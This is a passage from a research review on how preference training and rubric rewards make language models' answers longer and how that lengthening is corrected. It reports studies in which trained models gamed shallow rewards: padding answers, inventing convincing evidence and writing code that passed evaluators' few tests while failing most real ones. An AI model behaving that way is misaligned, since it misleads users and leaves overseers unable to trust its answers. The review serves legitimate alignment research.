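| GPT-4.1 with medical rubrics | Typically 150 to 370 words | Slightly worse in longer answers |
| GPT-4o comparing two copies | About 750 to 6,000 words | Generally worse in longer answers |
| Skywork reward model | About 750 to 6,000 words | Roughly steady |

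Studies of how length affects error detection tested people and automatic checkers on different answers, and the lengths barely overlap. Kamoi and colleagues compared people and language models on the same flawed answers, and people did much better, but those answers were short. The only study to directly measure how length affects human error detection used 24 people and seven errors. It covered lengths only up to 150 words, which is about where the difference in length between a terse answer and a wordy one begins to matter. For answers of several hundred words or more, the evidence that people miss more errors is indirect. It comes mostly from the finding that longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgment.

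A better experiment would place the same errors in answers of perhaps 100, 400 and 1,500 words and assign the versions to readers at random. It would need many more than seven errors and a record of how long people spent reading. Some readers should choose between two answers, as raters do, because marking a single answer as right or wrong is a different task.

The experiment would also need to vary how many errors each answer contains. These tests planted one error in each answer, but long answers usually have more errors than short ones. Suppose a 100-word answer has one error and a 500-word answer has six, roughly as the error rates in the GPT-4o biographies imply. If a reader has an independent 30% chance of noticing each error, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one in the long answer, compared with 30% in the short one. On average, she would still miss about four of the six errors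 in the long answer.

So a reader could become more likely to reject long answers while missing more false claims in total. Her chances of catching each error are probably not independent, though, since someone who skims one paragraph is likely to skim the next. When a long answer has only one serious mistake, as the paracetamol answer does, she has a single chance to catch it.

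## What training on these judgments produces

Training pushes a language model towards whatever scores higher, so a developer needs to know how a rater's scores change with answer length. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a rater who is short of time could favour long answers despite disliking mistakes.

Suppose an answer makes n claims, each false with probability p. The rater has time to check m of them, which she picks at random, and when she checks a false claim she recognises it with probability d. She gives the answer a points for every claim and takes off b points for every error she catches:

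score = a × n − b × (errors caught)

Let p = 0.05, m = 5 and d = 0.8. On average she catches 5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.2 errors in any answer with at least five claims. The scores below use a = 1 and b = 30, so one caught error lowers a score by as much as 30 claims raise it.

| | 10 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, on average | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of errors caught when she checks five claims | 40% | 10% |
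| Score when she checks five claims | 4 | 34 |
| Score when she checks every claim | −2 | −8 |

This rater penalizes mistakes heavily, but she scores the 40-claim answer 30 points higher when she checks only five claims. Once n exceeds m, another claim adds a to the score and, on average, nothing to the errors she catches, so the longer answer scores higher whatever b is. If she checks every claim, another claim changes the score by a − b × p × d on average. Here that is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the shorter answer scores higher. With these values of p and d, extra claims lower the score whenever the penalty for a caught error is more than 25 times the credit for a claim.

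The result depends on the rater checking a fixed number of claims, since one who checked a fixed share of every answer could still favour the shorter one. It doesn't depend on the points system. If she instead rejects any answer in which she catches an error, she rejects about 18% of answers at either length. The arithmetic also keeps p constant, but the GPT-4o biographies became less accurate with length, which would add errors that she mostly misses.

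If real raters and reward models behave like this, training on their judgments should make answers longer and leave more errors in them. Checking more of each answer before assigning the reward should reduce both effects.

### How answers grew in 2023

Singhal and colleagues tested how RLHF affects the length of a model's answers. They started with versions of Meta's Llama 7B that had learned to imitate example answers, then trained them with RLHF on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack Exchange supplied 100,000 pairs of technical answers with their upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that no human judged. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions that made one less helpful, and the other counts as the preferred reply.

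| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer had won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before RLHF | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after RLHF | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the correlations among eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't arise because some questions need longer answers than others.

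The longer answer had won only slightly more than half of the WebGPT pairs, but the reward model trained on those pairs scored longer answers much higher. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model picked the winners over several passes through the data. On most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, so it had learned little from them. It became confident mostly on pairs that the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer. The data's slight preference for longer answers became a strong one in the reward model because length was the easiest thing to learn.

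To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers compared answers from before and after training within the same 20-token band, where length can't explain a gain. On WebGPT only about 2% of the gain occurred within bands, and the rest came from answers moving into longer ones. The 2% figure is imprecise because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. In another run, a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model kept answers shorter, and the within-band share was 15%. On Stack Exchange the share was 53%, but the effect of length may be larger than this implies, since answers were already close to the 256-token limit and had little room to grow.

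Singhal and colleagues then discarded the learned reward and replaced it with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length formula scores an answer by how close its length is to a target, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, regardless of content. On WebGPT, the simulated annotators preferred the model trained on this formula to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The length formula did slightly better than the learned reward on Stack Exchange (59% against 58%) and RLCD (64% against 63%).

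Length alone doesn't explain the annotators' choices. On WebGPT, the model trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate was 48%. So training for length must also have changed something else that the annotators valued. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drift discourages repetition and other easy ways to fill space, so the model becomes more descriptive instead. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

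An example from Singhal and colleagues shows how added explanation can introduce an error. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After RLHF, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but its long explanation claimed that a magnetic force between the two metals would separate them. The magnet actually attracts the iron and leaves the aluminium behind. A rater who checks only the choice would approve the whole answer. Singhal and colleagues didn't count such errors, so it's unclear whether they became more common after RLHF.

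These results come from small models from 2023. The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave almost no extra reward for length in ordinary mathematics solutions, so training with them would probably lengthen such answers much less.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues also tried to break the link between reward and length. Some of their changes affected only the RLHF stage, not the reward model. On WebGPT they tripled the penalty for drift, rescaled the rewards, or removed answers above a certain length from training. Average answers then fell from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still longer than the 100 tokens at the start. Against the model from standard training, the version with the tripled penalty won 45% of comparisons, the one with rescaled rewards won 49%, and the one trained without long answers won 48%. Rescaling and removing long answers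 therefore reduced quality little or not at all, as the annotators measured it.

The same changes worked less well on the other datasets. Subtracting points for length stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, and removing long answers failed on Stack Exchange and RLCD. If a reward model scores answers mainly by length, a model that can't write longer ones has few other ways to raise its score.

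Changing the preference data had larger but less consistent effects. The researchers balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length.

| Reward model after balancing | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and score | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correct choices on unseen pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
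| Correct choices before balancing | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's length preference, but also nearly all of its ability to identify the preferred answer. On RLCD, the length preference remained, presumably because some other feature of the pairs still favored longer answers.

Stack Exchange was the one dataset where training on balanced data worked. The reward model was still clearly better than chance, and RLHF with it produced answers of 148 tokens, down from 203 before RLHF. The annotators preferred these answers to those from standard training 57% of the time. This shows that RLHF can improve a model while shortening its answers.

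Another method taught the reward model to prefer relevant answers by adding artificial pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question. It cut the length correlation on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy. On RLCD, however, the trained model's answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than with standard training.

DPO also made answers longer, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than with RLHF, but the two kinds of training weren't deliberately matched in strength, so the difference may not be due to the method.

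A reward model trained to prefer harmless answers, by contrast, scored longer answers slightly lower (correlation about −0.3), and RLHF with it didn't increase length. This makes sense if each extra claim is likely to lose more than it gains. A refusal, for example, is short and rarely harmful. Singhal and colleagues also noticed that the trained model's outputs eventually started to look strange, so a reward that favours brevity can go wrong too.

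### Wrong answers that people approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from before and after RLHF, and measured whether the answers were true by using tasks where the researchers already knew the correct result. Singhal and colleagues had done neither with their trained models.

One task was reading comprehension. A model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words) and a question with two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, not enough time to read the whole passage. The other task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. The evaluators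 earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on earlier, untimed human judgments of similar arguments and another on about 39,000 votes from Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The dataset has an average of 34 tests per problem. This reward is similar to the judgment of the rater in the arithmetic, who checks a few things and gives credit for the rest.

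| Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

To make the comparison fair, these rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Overall approval also rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, worse than random guessing.

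The evaluators appeared to try at least as hard after RLHF as before. On the reading task, they used their full three minutes in both cases. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but after RLHF its evidence was more convincing, it no longer contradicted itself, and its errors of reasoning were subtler. After RLHF, its programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had trouble following them and relied on tests instead. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.1% of the dataset's tests, and its layout was clear enough for evaluators to notice that it missed a condition. The program from after RLHF passed only 32.6%, but it passed all three tests that the evaluators wrote.

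Wen and colleagues don't report whether the answers also became longer. They may have, since some of the trained model's arguments include lengthy quotations with statistics. But training may also have lowered d, the chance of recognising a false claim, without raising n. Wrong approvals rose by about 24 points with both reading rewards, although only one came from Arena votes, where a preference for long answers is well documented. This is only weak evidence that d fell without a rise in n, because the judgments of arguments may have favoured length too.

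To check that the rewards caused the effect, the researchers also trained models directly on whether each answer was correct, and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. The models got better at the tasks, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. So reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make a model misleading, and most of the effect probably comes from the gap between what the reward measures and what is true.

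The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and only ten people judged the programs. Training might improve correctness more in more capable models, which would leave fewer wrong answers for people to approve, but the remaining errors could be harder to catch. We can't tell from this experiment which effect would be larger.

### Rubrics that reward coverage

Developers can also train a model on a rubric. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. Gunjal et al. (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that rubric rewards beat direct ratings from an LLM judge by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain may be better evidence of accuracy, because extra words can raise a score on HealthBench but not on multiple-choice questions.

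In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. The researchers checked the results with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

Part of the problem was the judge that supplied the reward. When GPT-4o-mini graded answers to the medical prompts, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or implied something without stating it. With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

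However, a better judge solved only part of the problem. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge for training on the medical prompts, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts if they followed the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
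| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the criteria in the rubrics. In a sample of 500 prompts with about 26 criteria each, 90.2% of the weight went to things that an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and 8.6% went to accuracy or to things it should avoid. Farrow and colleagues described this gap in coverage, which applies to padding as well as to errors. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

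The extra incorrect claims could come from length alone. The lower ratings for factual correctness suggest that precision fell too, but a judge may mark an answer down for having more errors in total. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between rubric criteria, length and errors as a correlation. They ran each set-up only once, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the numbers.

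In a later experiment, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern and tested its cause more directly. In *Eat Your Precision*, they trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics, with a different judge. Average length rose from 2,432 to 9,195. These figures are presumably in characters, since the training run allowed only 2,000 tokens, which would mean an increase from roughly 400 words to 1,500. The share of rubric criteria the model met rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the share of its sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Without a rubric, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers only 3.1% of the time.

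If sentences were about equally long before and after, the amount of necessary and correct text roughly doubled while everything else grew about fivefold. The sentence score counts padding and errors together, so most of the additional text could be true but useless. Ryu and colleagues also tried adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against padding and one against false claims. This barely helped. Answers still averaged 8,457 and won only 4.3% of comparisons, probably because two criteria carry little weight among so many others.

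A reward that checked every sentence did help. When Ryu and colleagues combined rubric coverage with the share of sentences that were necessary and correct, average length fell to 3,533 and the win rate against the original model rose to 68.0%. The model still met 32.5% of the rubric criteria. Because only the reward changed, these shifts in length and quality are better evidence of cause than the earlier correlations. They also agree with the arithmetic, in which longer answers stop scoring higher once the rater checks every claim and penalises errors heavily enough.

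The two experiments have a lot in common, including the small model, the medical rubrics and the instructions for judging without a rubric, so they confirm each other less than two unrelated studies would. The effect was milder on science prompts in both. Ryu and colleagues found that answers grew from 2,673 to 4,453 and still won 38.6% of comparisons, close to the 37.6% that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their more accurate judge.

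Neither team had people compare the long answers with the short ones. Recent LLM judges penalized the extra length, but Showdown voters usually preferred longer answers, so they might have disagreed. A developer who relied on rubrics could also have missed the decline, because with the more accurate judge, the medical model's HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

### Length in released chatbots

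Outsiders rarely know what judgments a company used to train a chatbot, but Arena disclosed one case in April 2025. Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena's leaderboard, and visitors questioned whether it was the version available to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

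The episode shows that a major developer tuned a model to win this kind of vote. The statement doesn't mention length, so it isn't evidence that Meta did this by making answers longer. It also doesn't say whether the customised version was less accurate.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured length directly in 76 models. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a short reply: unclear messages such as "help" or a row of dots, factual questions such as who wrote *1984*, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest sufficient reply and counted how many more characters each model used. A model's score is the average of its median excess lengths for the three kinds of prompt.

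The least wordy model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, scored 23, and the wordiest, GLM-4.5, scored 1,427. The public version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked 55th, at 343, but Meta tuned a different version for voters. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier (correlation 0.21). Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

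OpenAI's main models show a rise followed by a fall.

| OpenAI model | Extra characters |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 253 |
| GPT-4o | 167 |
| GPT-5 | 101 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 |

Much of the change came from the coding prompts, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote a median of 616 extra characters and GPT-5.2 wrote only 21. On unclear messages, GPT-5.2 was wordier than GPT-4 Turbo (190 against 79). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote at length on Showdown, scored 540, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 226. The published ranking covers only models available at the end of 2025.

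These scores can't show that preference training made any model wordy. OpenAI used RLHF for GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and that model is the least wordy. Its replies to patients in the Ayers study were four times as long as the physicians', so a model that answers simple questions briefly can still write long answers to open ones. Borisov and colleagues think training after the initial phase shapes this behaviour, but they didn't compare models before and after it.

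They also didn't check whether the extra text was true. One of their examples contains an error that they don't mention. When they asked Grok 4.1 Fast for the smallest planet in the solar system, it correctly answered Mercury, but in the extra text it gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and then falsely added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

### Which steps the same experiment has shown

The worry about length bias is that judgments favour longer answers, training on those judgments makes answers longer, the longer answers contain more false claims, and people approve them anyway. Each of the main experiments measured only some of these steps.

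| Step | Singhal and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Mahmoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward favours longer answers | Yes | Not reported | Yes, as a correlation |
| Training makes answers longer | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Trained answers contain more false claims | Not measured | Correctness barely changed | Yes |
| People approve more wrong answers | Not measured | Yes | Not measured |

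Longer answers are the best-established effect of training on these judgments. Singhal and colleagues traced the effect from the preference data through the reward model to the finished answers, and showed that changing the data could reverse the growth in length. Developers have since changed their reward models, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain. Ryu and colleagues found that it was still large with rubric rewards in 2026, at least for a small model.

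Mahmoud and colleagues linked longer answers to more false claims within the same training runs. But their strongest judges marked the longer answers down once they no longer had to follow the rubric. The rubric didn't catch the errors, much as the medical rubrics in the previous section didn't catch planted ones. This doesn't show that a human reader would miss them too.

Of the studies covered here, only Wen and colleagues show that RLHF led people to approve more wrong answers, and they can't say how much length contributed. Separate evidence that length itself makes errors harder for people to catch is thin. Wen and colleagues could start with their existing data by counting the words in the answers their evaluators judged. If wrong approvals rose just as much among answers that had not grown longer, length would not be the main explanation.

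## Removing length from the training signal

Developers could keep training on preferences without making answers ever longer if they could remove the effect of length from the scores. Singhal and colleagues tried countermeasures such as balancing the data, but these often made the reward model less accurate or worked on only some datasets. Other researchers have changed how the reward model or the language model learns from preferences.

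Most papers on removing length from the training signal report shorter answers, higher win rates or both. A higher win rate is hard to interpret if the judge has a length bias, and neither result shows that the answers contain fewer errors.

### Separating length from quality

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together, a large one with seven billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. The small model had a higher learning rate and read answers with random noise added. For each pair of answers, they multiplied the two models' win probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 100%, so the large model had less to learn from pairs that the small one already predicted well. If the small model gives the winner an 80% chance because that answer is longer, the large model can stay at 50% and the combined prediction is still 80%.

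A small model that learns quickly tends to pick up simple patterns, and noise obscures an answer's meaning more than its length. The small model should therefore absorb the length preference, and the researchers discard that model before RLHF.

Standard RLHF lengthened one starting model's answers from 513 to 689 (presumably characters, since answers could not exceed 512 tokens), while RLHF with the corrected reward model lengthened them only to 586. Counting a tie as half a win, human raters preferred the corrected model's answers to those from standard RLHF 57% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 60% of the time. The human result matters more because GPT-4 may itself have a length bias, but the human comparison covered a limited number of answers.

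The correction only partly removed the correlation between length and score, which fell from 0.18 to 0.14 for that model and from 0.39 to 0.24 for another. The method does not specifically train the small model to learn length, so discarding what it learns may also remove other simple clues to quality, such as signs that an answer is a refusal.

In *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland dealt with length explicitly. They gave one reward model two outputs, a quality score Q and a length score L, and trained it to predict the winner from Q + L. They also added a penalty:

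penalty = |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

Here corr is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The penalty reaches its lowest value, −1, when L has a correlation of 1 with length and Q has a correlation of 0 with length. RLHF then uses only Q.

The correction reduced Kendall's rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of those pairs. But when people had preferred the shorter answer, the corrected reward model still chose the longer one 55% of the time, down from 61%.

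One possible reason is that the penalty measures correlation across answers to different prompts. These invented scores show how that can hide a length preference:

| Prompt | Length of answer | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | 50 tokens | 1.4 |
| Quick fact | 100 tokens | 2.8 |
| Essay | 400 tokens | 1.2 |
| Essay | 450 tokens | 2.6 |

The correlation between length and score across the four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores 1.4 points higher. A language model can't choose its prompts, so it would raise its score by writing the longer answer every time. Singhal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt.

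*ODIN* compared language models whose answers had similar average lengths, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, so that a judge's preference for long answers would have little effect. At all three lengths, eight college students preferred answers from the model trained with *ODIN*'s method to those from a model trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The guidelines told the students to consider brevity and directness, so they may have been less tolerant of padding than ordinary users.

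### Comparing short and long answers as groups

Correlation can also miss a nonlinear length effect. If medium-length answers score highest, for example, the correlation between length and score could be close to zero. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a stricter condition in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They started from counterfactual invariance, the idea that a reward model should give an answer the same score if only its length changes.

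Testing this directly would take two versions of each answer that differ only in length. Wang and colleagues considered such pairs too hard to make, so they relied on a consequence of the idea. Under their assumptions, a reward model that ignores length should give short and long answers the same spread of scores. They sorted answers into length bands and trained the reward model to minimise

preference loss + λ × (sum of the differences between bands)

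The preference loss is the usual penalty for failing to predict which answer won. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the distribution of scores differs between each pair of length bands, and λ sets how much those differences count. A reward model can have the same distribution of scores in every band and still score a particular answer higher when someone pads it.

With a larger λ, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher among 50 answers to the same prompt. Language models trained on the corrected rewards beat the starting model more often than models trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty did. Wang and colleagues presented these results as graphs and did not check the answers for errors.

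Their clearest figures are for a different shortcut. They built training data in which the preferred answer usually opened with "Yes, you are right." For 93% of test prompts, a language model trained by RLHF with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 of its answers. The better of their two corrections cut that share to 20%. The penalty can therefore suppress a known shortcut, though a fixed phrase is much easier to isolate than length.

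### Fitting the length effect as a curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured how length affects reward scores before correcting for it. They trained an ordinary reward model, then a much smaller model to predict its scores from length alone. The scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that suits short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much.

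The small model learns only to correlate with the scores, so its curve has the right shape but no fixed scale, and it can't simply be subtracted from the reward. Instead, the researchers resumed training the reward model with a penalty for any correlation with the curve. They alternated between training the two models every eight steps so that the curve could follow any remaining length effect.

The table shows how often reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B chose the answer that people had preferred.

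| Reward model | Longer answer had won | Shorter answer had won | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Method from *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

The fitted curve brought the first two columns much closer together. Out of every 100 pairs, it lost about four correct choices where the longer answer had won and gained slightly fewer than four where the shorter one had. Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue that the ordinary model had got the lost choices right by using a shortcut. That is probably true of some of them, but in others the longer answer may have been better.

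The researchers then had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and trained language models on the new labels with DPO. The language model trained on the ordinary reward model's labels gave answers averaging 254 tokens, and the one trained on the corrected reward model's labels averaged 174. GPT-4 preferred the first model to its starting point 61.7% of the time and the second 67.3% of the time, or 58.6% and 62.2% after adjusting for length. If GPT-4 leans towards longer answers, as some tests found, that bias would have lowered the second model's win rate, which makes its higher unadjusted result more convincing.

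### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) changes the training formula instead. In the two human preference datasets it used, the winning answers were only slightly longer on average than the losing ones, at 80 tokens versus 76 for dialogue and 38 versus 35 for summaries. Ordinary DPO still taught a small model to write answers about twice as long as those in the data.

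The researchers started from the quantity that RLHF maximises, R − λD, and charged a price α for every token:

R − α|y| − λD

where |y| is the length of answer y in tokens. In the same symbols, DPO's own score for an answer is s(y) = λ log(p(y) / p₀(y)), where p and p₀ are the answer's probabilities now and before training. The model that maximises the new quantity has s(y) = R − α|y|, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Rearranging gives R = s(y) + α|y|, and putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the quantity to minimise for each pair:

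−log σ( s(w) − s(l) + α(|w| − |l|) )

Here w is the winning answer, l is the losing one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Without the final term, this is ordinary DPO. That term has the same form as the one Scale AI added to its leaderboard, but developers choose α in advance, and Scale estimated its weight from the votes.

Suppose α is 0.01 and training has not yet begun, so s is zero for both answers. Ordinary DPO gives the recorded winner a 50% chance of being preferred. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, the length term adds 1 and raises the chance to 73%. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the chance falls to 27%. Training adjusts the model in proportion to how far this chance is below 100%, so the model learns nearly three times as much from the short winner as from the long one.

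*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports having to reverse the sign of this term, presumably because of an error in an earlier version of the paper. Anyone implementing the method can check the sign by confirming that the loss is smaller when the winner is longer.

Adding the length term made answers much shorter and had no statistically significant effect on win rates as judged by GPT-4. Park and colleagues compared it with the other obvious way to keep answers short, a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the same average length, the models with the length term had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The length term therefore let a model change more in other ways while its answers stayed short. The comparison used one model size and two fairly small datasets.

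Park and colleagues also found that length bias may not show up in the training data. DPO's scores had little or no correlation with length on the original pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in scores on answers that the trained models wrote.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another change to DPO that shortened answers by 10% to 40% and improved performance in the paper's own tests.

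### Teaching models to obey a limit

A model that writes shorter answers may still ignore a request for a particular length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* addresses this by adding word limits to the prompts in existing preference data. When the longer answer had won, the researchers made two new training pairs. In one, the limit was high enough for both answers, and the longer one still won. In the other, the limit fell between their lengths, so the longer answer broke it and lost. When the shorter answer had won, it stayed the winner under both limits. The researchers then used DPO to train on the original and new pairs.

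They tested the result on 802 prompts, each with a length limit equal to that of the shortest answer from three strong models of the time. An answer that exceeded the limit lost automatically. GPT-4 compared each remaining answer with that shortest answer, without seeing the limit. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate of answers within the limit |
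|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| DPO with a length term (α = 0.1) | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| DPO with stated limits | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

The win rate tripled, but almost all of the gain came from keeping within the limit. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4 preferred the three models about equally often. The method mostly taught the model to follow a length instruction, which is useful when a user gives one. When the prompt had no limit, the model's answers averaged 220 words, against 211 after ordinary DPO, so the training did not make them shorter.

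### Whether zero is the right target

The corrections to the reward model all push it towards scores that have no relationship with length. This would be a mistake if people have good reason to want more detail for some requests. Zhao, Cai and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, noting that people usually rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for long answers. They leave open whether the true correlation between human preference and length is zero.

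If longer answers in a dataset contain more of what people need, the penalty would make even a reward model that judged content perfectly score answers less accurately. Newer reward models may already overcorrect, since those that Fein and colleagues tested often ranked a long, correct mathematics solution below a wrong one.

Developers don't have to remove length from the training signal completely. They can adjust both the weight on the penalty and the coefficient α, and preferences for detailed answers still favour longer responses during training. But to choose the weight, developers need a separate way to tell when the correction is strong enough. If they relied on win rates, a judge that prefers length would lead them to correct too little, and one that dislikes length would lead them to correct too much.

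It may be better to let the target length depend on the request. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* rejects the idea of a single best length and has users specify the length they want. This works for people who know what they want, but most prompts don't include a word limit, so the model still needs a sensible default. Zhao, Cai and colleagues also mention ALBM, a method that uses a separate component to analyse the prompt and adjust the reward to suit it.

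The objection is much weaker against Wang and colleagues' original definition, which requires a score to stay the same when only the length changes. Such a score can still be higher when an answer adds useful detail, because the detail changes the content too. The problem comes from replacing that definition with a rule that long and short answers must score alike on average. Fein and colleagues later came closer to the original idea, at least for mathematics, by comparing concise and verbose solutions to the same problem.

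### What happened to the errors

None of these experiments shows that a method reduces the errors people fail to notice. The researchers mostly measured length and preference.

| Method | Effect on length | Evidence of quality | Check of factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Less growth during RLHF | People and GPT-4 | None |
| *ODIN* | Compared at equal lengths | People and GPT-4 | Multiple-choice test |
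| Wang and colleagues | Shorter answers ranked higher | Win rate against the starting model | None |
| Zhao, Cai and colleagues | 254 to 174 tokens with DPO | GPT-4, with and without length adjustment | None |
| Park and colleagues | Much less growth during DPO | GPT-4 | None |
| *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* | Far fewer answers over the limit | GPT-4 | None |

The only direct check of truthfulness used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The starting model in *ODIN* chose the true answer 32.7% of the time. RLHF raised this to 33.7–33.9% with the ordinary reward model and 34.6–34.7% with the corrected one. The corrected model's advantage is small, at less than one percentage point, and the test measures which of several listed answers a model favours, not how many mistakes it makes in the answers it writes.

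The Qwen answers became 31% shorter, so they probably contain fewer false claims, but also fewer true ones. The experiments didn't test whether readers would be more likely to notice the remaining errors, because the human raters only chose between answers and were not asked to find mistakes.

Removing length from the reward leaves the reward's other weaknesses in place. For example, Wen and colleagues found that models invented convincing evidence after RLHF, and a length correction would not lower the reward for doing so.

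Ryu and colleagues tested a sentence-by-sentence reward that addresses this more directly, but an automatic judge decided which sentences were correct, so any error the judge missed would still earn credit.

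## Length-controlled evaluation

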